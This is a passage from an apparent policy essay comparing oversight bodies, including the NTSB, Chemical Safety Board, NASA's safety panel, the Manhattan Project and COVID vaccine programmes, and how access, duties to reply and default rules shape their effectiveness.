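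The acting secretary said he wanted to stop the misuse of resources and make the committees serve national security. He dismissed the members of every committee, so the decision is weak evidence that he wanted to stop this inquiry in particular. Whatever his reason, new members would have had to be appointed, pass security checks and learn the case from the beginning.

### The case for political control

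Governments have had some good reasons for changing or closing such bodies. NIH said in 2014 that it routinely rotates advisory committee members to bring in fresh perspectives, and that it had renewed the dismissed scientists' terms several times. Dismissing them after nine years was reasonable, and NIH had replacements ready. The new board was also much more active than the old one, though the funding pause probably explains most of that.

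The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) criticized the biosecurity rules themselves, citing decades of weak enforcement, too little transparency and a lack of oversight from the top. The new policy still relies on researchers to say whether their own work is dangerous, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they say it isn't, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. These audits and penalties partly address the complaint about enforcement, but they don't explain why the government needed to leave out the existing board, which had itself recommended stronger oversight.

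In 2026 White House officials defended the dismissal of the National Science Board on legal grounds, according to COSSA's *Trump Administration Fires National Science Board*. They said a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Arthrex*, raised doubts about whether people without Senate confirmation could exercise the board's powers. Legal experts disagreed about whether this justified the dismissals. The argument concerns official powers, so it gives much less reason to dismiss a purely advisory committee.

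Some politicians defend political control more generally. The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) reports that Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, said every president expects advisers to follow "executive and legislative priorities". Voters can punish a president for mishandling a hazard, but they cannot remove his advisers. A president may also distrust experts chosen by his opponents and ignore their advice, which makes it of little use to him.

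These are good arguments for letting a government choose its advisers, but weaker ones for letting it dismiss them during an inquiry. An advisory body cannot block a decision, so an unwelcome report can do little more than embarrass the government. Congress and the public may also need the findings. If the government can end an inquiry at any time, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so to get better advisers or to avoid the findings.

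A government can replace its advisers without leaving their seats empty. NSABB's charter lets members stay after their terms expire until their successors arrive, so a new secretary can choose his own people without interrupting the board's work. The White House instead dismissed members of the National Science Board without replacing them, and by 17 May 2026, 23 days later, it had not announced when it would appoint anyone.

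## Access to information and the fate of advice

A government can give an oversight body a full membership, a regular timetable and a good budget, and still get little from it. The body may never learn what the industry already knows, or it may learn this but find that nobody acts on its advice.

### Kinds of access

The strongest kind of access is a right to inspect, which lets officials enter a site, examine the equipment and question the workers, sometimes without notice. A right to demand documents and testimony, usually by subpoena, is weaker because the body has to know what to ask for and the company wrote the documents. Voluntary disclosure is the weakest kind because the company decides what to show and when. The Cyber Safety Review Board depended on it, as do the agreements under which AI companies let governments test their models.

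Secrecy reduces the value of all three. If only a few people may read the evidence, fewer experts can spot what is missing from it, and outsiders cannot check the conclusions.

Voluntary disclosure works better when people have little to lose by reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. These reports reveal hazards that an inspector would probably never see, but not how common those hazards are, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

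### How selective disclosure misleads

Suppose a company tests its product many times and a fraction q of the tests find a problem. It passes on every clean result to the oversight body, but only a fraction p of the bad ones. The share of bad results among those the body sees is then

s = pq / (pq + 1 − q)

If a fifth of a company's tests find a problem, and the company passes on only a quarter of those but all of the others, the oversight body sees a problem in about 6 per cent of results instead of 20. With ten times as many tests, the share would still be 6 per cent, and the body would be more confident in the wrong figure. Extra meetings and staff would not correct it either.

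Knowing how many tests took place would help an oversight body a great deal. Out of 100 tests, the company shows 80 clean results and 5 bad ones. A body that knows the total can see that 15 results are missing. If it assumes that all 15 were bad, it gets back to a rate of 20 per cent bad results.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers' suspicion can force companies to disclose everything. If buyers assume the worst about anything a seller hides, any seller whose results are better than the worst gains by revealing them. But this works only if the audience knows the information exists and can penalize silence. It fails if a company can avoid running an awkward test, or if an oversight body has no way to act on its suspicions.

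### The Longview paper mill

On 26 May 2026 a tank of hot caustic liquid collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). KNKX's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026) reports that contractors warned the owner, Nippon Dynawave, at least three times that the walls had thinned dangerously. Managers could choose when to repair the tank, and they kept it in use for 43 weeks.

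Two state agencies already had the power to inspect the mill and fine its owner. Washington's ecology department had issued 54 violation notices since 2016, and its labour department had investigated more than a dozen safety complaints since 2018, according to the Associated Press' *Records reveal safety complaints, poor maintenance*. Labour inspectors were due at the mill in the week of the collapse to ask about two workers' complaints unrelated to the tank. Apparently nobody had told the inspectors about the contractors' warnings.

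The agencies had also imposed only small fines before the accident, totaling less than $50,000. Afterwards the state imposed more than $10 million in fines for 75 workplace safety violations and for environmental damage. Nippon Dynawave plans to appeal and says the state left out important facts about what it had done.

### The duty to reply

Officials can often leave a recommendation unanswered. But American law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer every recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the Secretary has 90 days to accept the recommendation in full, accept part of it or refuse it, and must propose a timetable when accepting and give reasons when refusing. The Department of Transportation's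 *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on all open ones.

The NTSB grades each reply to its recommendations as acceptable or unacceptable and publishes the grade. According to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the Secretary also has to report to Congress on the recommendations, and the board sends Congress its comments on that report. Refusing a recommendation therefore takes some work and leaves a public record. By contrast, Briggs could hold the British MAUD report in 1941 without acting on it, partly because he had no deadline for answering it.

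Private companies have no such duty. In 2023 the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, made five recommendations to the owner of an Ohio resin plant where an explosion had killed one worker. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* reports that the company ignored letters sent in December 2023, February 2026 and September 2026. The company had pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion nine days before the last letter.

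Agencies can be required to reply to advice without being required to act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later rated the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) replies to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*. One dispute is about receivers that pick up other aircraft's position broadcasts and warn pilots of nearby traffic. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their positions, and the NTSB wants them to carry these receivers too. Its simulations suggest that the receivers could have given the airliner's crew 59 seconds' warning and the helicopter's crew 48.

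The FAA has not told the NTSB whether it will write such a rule. It has reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, is reviewing them in six more, and has issued a directive on keeping helicopters and aeroplanes apart. The NTSB has taken its case to Congress. In a published comparison of two bills, it concluded that only one would require the receivers, and that this bill would require them everywhere the NTSB had recommended.

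### Two investigators that can only recommend

Poor access to information explains little of what happens to the advice of the NTSB and the CSB, at least once an accident has happened. Both can enter accident sites and subpoena witnesses and documents. Federal law also keeps their conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to hide things from them. Neither body can order anyone to change anything, and critics often blame the failures of advisory bodies on this lack of power. The two are a useful test of that explanation because Congress modelled the CSB on the NTSB, according to AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)*.

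| | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | 1967 | 1998 |
| Yearly budget | $145 million | $14 million |
| Staff | 416 in September 2025 | a few dozen |
| Deadline for replies | 90 days, Secretary of Transportation | 180 days, Environmental Protection Agency and Secretary of Labor |
| Length of major investigations | 12 to 20 months in three recent cases | usually 6 to 18 months |
| President's request for 2027 | $187 million | nothing |

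The NTSB's record shows that an oversight body can have a good deal of influence without enforcement powers. In 2025 it closed 125 recommendations and was satisfied with the recipient's action on 113 of them (90 per cent), according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That rate overstates how often recipients act satisfactorily, because the board can leave a recommendation open for years while it waits for a better answer. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable reply.

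The NTSB had 1,143 open recommendations in September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Dividing this by the number closed each year gives a rough average time open of about six years at the average closure rate for 2021–25, and about nine years at the lower rate of 2025. Recipients often make useful changes well before the board closes a recommendation, so the hazard may shrink sooner than these figures suggest.

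The board can be much faster in an emergency. In March 2025, within about two months of the Washington collision, it issued urgent recommendations about the airspace, and it says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. It also counted 356 safety measures that companies and agencies took in 2025 as a result of its investigations, some before it had made any formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle overran a platform in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit approaching the last station from 15 miles an hour to 5.

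The NTSB has ten times the CSB's budget, but its largest investigations have not been faster. It took 12 months to investigate the Washington collision, 17 to investigate a door plug that blew out of a Boeing 737, and 20 to investigate the ship that brought down a Baltimore bridge. The larger budget mostly lets the NTSB investigate more accidents. It adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, but it still lacked the resources to investigate hundreds of railway accidents that the law required it to investigate.

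The CSB is harder to assess. By its own count, it has closed more than 80 per cent of its recommendations since 1998, while the NTSB has closed about 93 per cent since 1967. The difference means little, because closed recommendations include refused ones and the NTSB has had 31 more years to close its older cases. The CSB can also publish important findings before an investigation ends. It released the contractor's conclusion about the Longview tank three months after the collapse, although KLOG's *Nippon Dynawave Disaster Investigation Update* reports that the full investigation could take up to two years.

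### Attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

The CSB is much less secure than the NTSB. In *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, Sherwood (2026) reports that only two of its five seats were filled in May 2026, and that President Trump's latest budget was his sixth attempt to end its funding. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* proposes $0. Congress has refused to end the funding each time so far, though a House subcommittee approved a 41 per cent cut, to about $8.2 million, according to Safety+Health. In September 2026 Congress postponed the decision with a stopgap law that funded federal agencies until 11 December, as described in the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

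The White House told Sherwood that the CSB was unconstitutionally independent of the president and duplicated the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). An earlier budget document, quoted in Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*, also included the complaint that the board recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce". Except for duplication, these objections apply equally to the NTSB, for which the same president requested $145 million plus $42 million to move its headquarters.

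The charge that the CSB duplicates other agencies' work deserves more attention. In Longview, the state's labour department published detailed findings within its legal limit of 180 days, well before the CSB is likely to finish. But the department was looking for violations by one employer, whereas the CSB looks for causes that other plants might share. CSB staff say no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters in this way.

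The White House removed one NTSB board member in May 2025 and another in March 2026. AVweb's *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* reports that a retirement on 2 October would leave three members, the minimum the board needs to act, unless a new one arrived first. In November 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by one of the removed members. Hoff (2026), in *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*, reports that the judge relied on a Supreme Court decision in June that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies without limit. Both boards' independence therefore now depends on the president's restraint and on Congress's control of their funding.

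### What the comparison cannot separate

The two boards differ in too many ways for anyone to say which difference matters most. Aviation has a few large manufacturers and one regulator that can ground any aircraft. Chemical plants are numerous and varied, and the EPA and OSHA share responsibility for them. Plane crashes get national attention and can kill people from anywhere, including members of Congress, whereas most victims of chemical accidents are workers or people who live nearby. The NTSB also has more money, and the main recipient of its advice has half as long to reply.

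The NTSB's own figures allow a slightly better comparison, because its powers are the same whichever agency it is advising.

| Agency receiving the advice | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
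| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 4 |

These are counts, not acceptance rates, and the board sends some agencies far more recommendations than others. But the ratio of settled to disputed advice varies so much among agencies that the recipient must matter a great deal. The many disputes with the FAA also show that a powerful partner regulator and a concentrated industry don't guarantee agreement.

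Responses to a July 2024 CSB study suggest that a duty to reply to advice may matter less than how difficult the advice is to carry out. The study advised plants to install valves that workers can close from a safe distance, and made recommendations to the American Petroleum Institute, the EPA and OSHA. The institute, an industry body with no legal duty to answer, strengthened its guidance in May 2026. The recommendations to the two government agencies were still open that November, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Video Highlights Need for Remote Isolation at Chemical Facilities*. The institute only had to revise a recommended practice, while the agencies would have to change binding requirements, which is slower and easier to challenge in court.

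Lack of power alone is therefore a poor explanation. The NTSB achieves a lot without it, and the agencies in Washington state missed the tank despite having power. But the NTSB's success depends partly on the power of regulators. If the FAA could not order airlines to fit a part, persuading the FAA would achieve much less. An advisory body in a field without such a regulator has to persuade each company separately, and the Ohio resin plant shows that this can fail.

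### NASA's safety panel and the Columbia accident

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire on the launch pad killed three Apollo astronauts. Its members were part-time outside experts who advised the head of NASA. NASA answered their recommendations in writing, and the panel printed the answers in its annual reports, so the panel already had much of the benefit of a duty to reply.

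The panel warned in its report for 2001 that NASA's current and planned budgets were too small even to maintain the space shuttle's safety. Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told a House subcommittee in April 2002 that he had never been so worried about the shuttle. He explained that he feared a gradual loss of safety margin that nobody would notice until it had gone too far, and was not worried about the next flight or two.

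The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken the edge of the left wing. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had good pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two days after the accident, *The New York Times* reported that NASA had earlier replaced five of the nine members of its safety advisory panel, and that some of those replaced thought their criticism was the reason. NASA said it wanted younger members with different skills.

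In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also criticised the safety panel, which it thought had too little influence on the agency. All nine panel members resigned the next month, saying this would give NASA a fresh start. In 2005 Congress required the panel to send its annual report to Congress as well as to NASA, which made it harder for the agency to keep the panel's warnings to itself.

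The criticism of the panel was only partly fair. The panel's warnings about money, staff and shrinking margins were close to the investigators' diagnosis, and it could not make NASA act on them. But it had not singled out foam as the danger. NASA could have followed its main advice, spent more on upgrades and staff, and still launched Columbia with the same tank.

### Wrong, late and ignored advice

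Advice is wrong if following it promptly would not have reduced the harm. It is late if it would have worked but arrived after the damage or the decision. It is ignored if it was right and on time and the recipient did nothing. People often confuse these three failures after a disaster, because in each case there is a report on file and the harm happened anyway.

The contractors' warnings at Longview were ignored. Many of the Office of Technology Assessment's studies were late, sometimes appearing after Congress had voted. Arthur Compton's report of May 1941 was wrong about the bomb because it considered only slow neutrons, and Bush would have gained little by acting on it faster. In the Columbia case, NASA did too little about the panel's general warning, but the panel gave no specific warning that would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

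An oversight body's advice can be wrong, late or ignored, and each failure needs a different remedy. A body that gives wrong advice probably needs better access to information or different experts. If its advice comes late, it can issue urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision. A duty to reply, publicity or legal power can help only when people ignore the advice.

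Hindsight often makes ignoring advice look worse than it was. After an accident, investigators find the one warning that came true, but the official who received it may have had dozens of others to consider. The FAA had 60 disputed NTSB recommendations at the end of 2025 and could not have adopted all of them at once. An advisory body can help officials choose by ranking its recommendations and saying what would happen without each one, and how soon.

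If an oversight body could enforce its advice, it would also enforce its mistakes. When the US biosecurity board reversed its advice on the bird flu papers after about three months, the journals could publish them without anyone having to lift a legal ban. Requiring officials to reply to advice carries less of this risk, because an official who thinks the advice is wrong can refuse it and explain why.

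## What mobilised programmes do differently

In a mobilised programme, unlike an advisory body, the people who analyse the problem also control the money and staff needed to act. The American atomic effort changed from an advisory body to a mobilised programme between October 1941 and September 1942 while keeping many of the same people, so it is a fairly clear example of what the change involved.

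### From committee to command

When Vannevar Bush raised the uranium question with Roosevelt in October 1941, the president agreed to broaden the programme, reorganise it and pay for it from a special source. According to Smyth, they also agreed to limit discussion of general policy to the president, the vice-president, the Secretary of War, the Army's chief of staff, Bush and James Conant. This Top Policy Group gave Bush direct access to the people who could commit the Army, the budget and the president. On 16 December he met two of the group's members and a Budget Bureau official, and they approved his plans for research and pilot plants, which he expected to cost four or five million dollars.

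In 1940 a $40,000 contract had taken 146 days, but by June 1942 decisions on much larger sums took only days. On 13 June Bush and Conant sent the group a plan for full-scale expansion, with a budget of about $90 million. Bush forwarded it to Roosevelt on 17 June and had it back with the president's initials by 19 June.

The programme then stalled for the summer. The Army put Colonel James Marshall in charge of its share of the work, and his new Manhattan District gave the project its name. According to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*, Marshall put off buying a production site in Tennessee, although the scientists wanted it at once, and nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between the scientists and the Army. The project had no higher priority for scarce materials than an ordinary explosives plant.

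On 17 September the Army put the project under Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating. The president's approval, the money and the plan had been in place for three months, so his quick progress is good evidence that a programme also needs a full-time head with authority over all of it. Some of the credit may belong to Bush and the Army, who had already agreed that the project needed a stronger officer.

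The scientists' committee continued in a smaller form under Conant, with Briggs still a member, and met about once a month from June 1942 to May 1943. Its recommendations were not binding but, Smyth writes, "were usually followed". Groves normally attended, so the person who could act on the advice heard it directly.

### Several methods and a deadline

In May 1942 Conant counted five ways of making material for a bomb, three that separated uranium-235 and two that produced plutonium. He thought them about equally likely to succeed. Taking all five to full production would commit the government to $500 million, but dropping any one might cause a serious delay.

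Funding all five methods raised the chance that at least one would work in time. If each method has a chance p of working in time, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n methods works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 40 per cent, funding five methods instead of one raises the chance of success from 40 to 92 per cent. The real gain was smaller, because the methods competed for the same physicists and materials.

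This insurance was expensive. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the two largest uranium separation plants at $990 million. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. In hindsight the government could have saved most of that money, but in 1944 the project's scientists found that plutonium would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned. If they had failed to invent a more difficult one, uranium would have been the only route left.

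Groves also set a deadline, announcing in September 1942 that he would decide by the end of the year which processes were likely to produce a bomb soonest. The Department of Energy acknowledges in its account that this could cut short normal scientific caution. The deadline may have led the project to abandon the centrifuge, which small teams later developed into the most efficient method of enriching uranium.

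The deadlines did not make the forecasts accurate. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt to expect completion in 1944, but the first test took place on 16 July 1945. The two types of bomb fell on Japan within three days of each other, which Ord credits to accurate timetabling, though he allows for some coincidence. But the July test had already used a plutonium bomb three weeks before the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima, so the two schedules were less closely matched than the dates of the attacks suggest.

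### The scale of the effort

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. Poor conditions led many to leave, so about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Brookings puts its total cost to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. By Ord's count, less than 1 per cent of the money was spent before Groves took charge, and the total would have paid for only nine days of the American war effort.

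About two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money went on construction. Research, the part of the project most like the work of an oversight body, cost about $144 million, or less than 8 per cent, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. But Ord points out that money could not produce many more first-rate physicists within a few years, so the sum understates how hard the research would be to repeat.

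### Two vaccine programmes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American and British governments set up similar programmes. The United States launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 under Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and General Gustave Perna. Britain had created its Vaccine Taskforce in April, and Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, became its chair in May. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported on the Taskforce in December 2020, and the Government Accountability Office reviewed the American programme in February 2021.

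| | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed | UK Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line to the top | Bush to the president | Health and defence secretaries | Chair to the prime minister |
| Money | $1.89 billion to the end of 1945 | Almost $10 billion at the launch, more later | Up to £11.7 billion expected, including vaccination in England |
| Priority | Higher rating for materials | Priority ratings on 18 supply contracts | Orders placed before trial results |
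| Parallel methods | Up to five ways of making bomb material | Six vaccines of three types | Five vaccines of four types under contract by December 2020 |
| Deadline | In time for use in the war | First doses by January 2021 | As soon as possible |
| First success | Test on 16 July 1945 | Authorisation on 11 December 2020 | Approval on 2 December 2020 |

The sums are not directly comparable, because prices have risen and the British figure includes the cost of giving the injections. The British contracts alone covered up to 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion.

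Warp Speed delivered its first doses on time but was slower to deliver the rest. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. The programme had concentrated on making and shipping vaccines and left most of the work of vaccinating people to states with little money for it.

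### What earlier science had made possible

Supporters of mobilisation sometimes credit it with work that others had already done. Moderna, one of the companies in Warp Speed, gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, two months before the programme began. The trial could start so soon because researchers had spent years learning how to use messenger RNA in vaccines and had worked out how to hold the spike protein of a related coronavirus in the right shape. Pfizer, whose vaccine with the German company BioNTech was the first to win authorisation, took no US government money for development, though it had a $1.95 billion contract to sell the government 100 million doses.

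Warp Speed's main contribution was therefore to manufacturing. The Government Accountability Office found that companies kept most of the usual steps in developing a vaccine but overlapped them, for instance by starting large-scale production during the trials. A company would not normally risk this, because a failed trial makes the doses worthless. The government took on much of that risk. It could not have bought a vaccine that nobody knew how to design. Researchers have had large budgets to develop an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and have not succeeded.

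The atomic bomb depended on earlier science too. By December 1941 physicists had discovered fission and plutonium, and the British had shown on paper that a fast-neutron bomb should work. Britain is the closest comparison, since its scientists had this knowledge first but the country could not spare the industry to use it, and it did not test a bomb until 1952. However, the American project did more than build factories. It also had to solve scientific problems that nobody had foreseen, above all how to detonate plutonium.

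If an oversight body does not yet know how to measure a hazard, a large budget can pay for several lines of research at once but cannot guarantee that any will work.

### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

A mobilised programme rewards people for delivering its product, so a warning that might stop the work needs some other way to reach the people who decide. The Manhattan Project faced such a warning in the summer of 1942, when Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth and might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world.

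Two processes compete in very hot air. Nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, which releases energy and heats the air around them, while fast electrons radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the physicists looked at the ratio

S = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

As long as S stays above 1, the reaction dies out. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made this argument in an August 1946 paper. They chose pessimistic assumptions, such as treating nearly every close collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes them as still finding that losses always exceeded gains, although S fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air that much, and another kind of energy loss would then help stop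 the reaction.

The project handled the warning well in several ways. Oppenheimer took it to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Some of the best physicists in the country then checked the calculation, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Calculations at the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1979 confirmed their answer, ruling out a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

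The physicists' calculations were sounder than the process for checking them. As Ord notes, no outsider reviewed the calculations because of wartime secrecy, and everyone who made them was working on the bomb. The 1946 paper appeared a year after the first test and still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a later hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been reasoning further beyond what they knew.

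Ord's main evidence that such a check can fail is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got one three times as large, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The comparison is slightly unfair to Teller's colleagues, who had more room for error. They needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another under assumptions unfavourable to their conclusion, whereas the Bravo team had to predict a figure. But a margin of 1.6 is small when a mistake could kill everyone on Earth. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second team to work on the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead. Either would have taken a few physicists some weeks.

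Nobody can tell from this episode whether the project would have stopped for a less reassuring answer.

### The Franck Report

In 1945 some of the project's scientists asked whether the United States should use the bomb at all. They had no regular way to raise such questions. Ord recounts that Roosevelt had decided in 1941 to keep scientists out of atomic policy, and that Bush then told them not to discuss it. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate at the Chicago laboratory, had sought an exception when he joined the project, and Compton had promised that he could put his views to somebody at the top before the bomb was used.

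Franck's seven-member committee, which included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished its report on 11 June 1945. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that if it attacked Japan without warning, it would lose the trust needed for an agreement on international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first.

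Franck took the report to Washington the next day but did not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Compton left it at Stimson's office with a covering letter pointing out that the report left out the lives a quick end to the war might save. Historians doubt that Stimson read the report. His advisers on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used without warning. The committee did ask a scientific panel about a demonstration, and on 16 June the panel's members, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of none likely to end the war.

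The proposal therefore got a limited hearing, from four capable people who had each led a large part of the project. They may have been right, since a demonstration could have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved. Franck's group was nearly right about how long the American lead would last, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. But their report came ten days after the Interim Committee's recommendation, and the answer they received within a week of finishing it came from people with a stake in the bomb's success. Szilard and 69 others petitioned the president in July. The petition never reached him, and according to Ord it encouraged Groves to dismiss many of the signatories.

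Meanwhile, Groves (1945), the official who knew the bomb best, predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* on 23 April that the bomb "should be a decisive factor" in winning the war sooner. The prediction may well have been correct, but Stimson received it from the person whose job was to produce the bomb.

### Secrecy, waste and outside scrutiny

Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. A few congressional leaders helped hide the money in larger spending bills, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the amount Congress authorised in 1944 alone at $800 million.

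By early 1945 it was getting harder to keep details of the Manhattan Project from Congress, as Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) described in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. The project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing rumours from constituents of great waste and expensive housing. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plutonium works in Washington state. Congressman Engel, who sat on the subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he did not know the nature of the project. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being", and letting four trusted members of Congress see the two main sites.

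Nobody outside the project could check whether the rumours of waste were true. Hiding the cost also created pressure to justify it later. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

The same secrecy worked much less well against foreign spies. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, expressed confidence that prompt action had stopped any substantial leak. But Soviet agents were inside the project and later passed on detailed bomb designs, so elected representatives who asked openly about the project learned less than the Soviet government did.

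The vaccine programmes show that a government can move quickly and still allow an audit. British auditors reported eight months after the Taskforce began, and American auditors reported nine months after Warp Speed began. The audits did not prevent waste, however. Warp Speed relied on a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, where workers contaminated one company's vaccine with ingredients from another's. In 2022 congressional investigators found that poor quality control there had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. One of the programme's own experts had warned in June 2020 that the plant would need close monitoring, but the programme evidently neglected the warning, much as a department can neglect an advisory committee.

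### After the emergency

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories in January 1947, after the wartime emergency had ended. The Department of Energy (2010) calls the project the organisational model for later American "big science". The commission later both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted.

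The vaccine programmes left less behind. The US health department had absorbed what remained of Warp Speed by the end of 2021. Britain divided the Taskforce's work between two other bodies in 2022, although one of the Taskforce's original aims had been to prepare the country for the next pandemic. The government also sold an unfinished vaccine manufacturing centre to a private company that year. Emergency money and attention are easiest to get when the danger is obvious, so a body that must watch for new hazards between emergencies cannot depend on them.

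### Mobilising for oversight

Both vaccine programmes left the decision on safety to a separate regulator, whereas Groves faced no regulator of this kind. In the United States, no company could distribute a vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration had authorised it. In October 2020 the agency asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose. President Trump complained that this would make approval before the November election harder, but the agency kept the requirement.

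Developing several vaccines in parallel also made it easier to pause one for safety. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer fell ill, and the American trial stayed closed for more than six weeks. Trials of other vaccines continued, so the pause did not hold up the whole programme. Officials in a government with only one candidate have a much stronger reason to dismiss a warning.

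A mobilised programme could serve oversight directly if it produced things that help people find or control a hazard, such as tests, inspectors or secure laboratories. Britain had the Vaccine Taskforce in mind when it set up its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. Progress on such products is easy to measure, but a programme judged on how many tests it builds might neglect hazards that none of them cover. The Manhattan Project made a similar mistake. Its scientists were trying to build a bomb before Germany did, yet the Americans made little effort to find out how far the Germans had got until the Allies were already fighting their way across Europe. Investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but the work went on. Nobody had decided in advance what would prompt them to reconsider whether to continue, such as evidence that the German programme had failed.

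An oversight programme would need that kind of trigger, a separate body with the power to stop the activity, and legal rights of access, which generals and large budgets cannot replace. The vaccine companies cooperated because they wanted the government's contracts, but a company whose product is under suspicion has less reason to. A well-funded government could have several teams build test networks like Zero Energy at the same time, but without a right of access it would still need each company's permission to test an unreleased model on them.

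## Design features that reduce the cost of delay

Few oversight bodies will get the money and rank of a mobilised programme. A government can still limit the damage from a slow body's delay by shortening the delay or by stopping the hazard from growing while the body deliberates.

### The default rule

Suppose a body takes D months to decide whether an activity may go ahead. With probability p the activity is dangerous and does harm worth h a month. Otherwise it is safe and brings benefits worth b a month. If nothing may proceed without approval, the expected loss from the delay is (1 − p)bD, because safe activities start late. If everything may proceed until the body objects, the expected loss is phD.

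Both losses grow with D, so a faster body helps under either rule. The choice of rule depends on the other three quantities, and requiring approval costs less when

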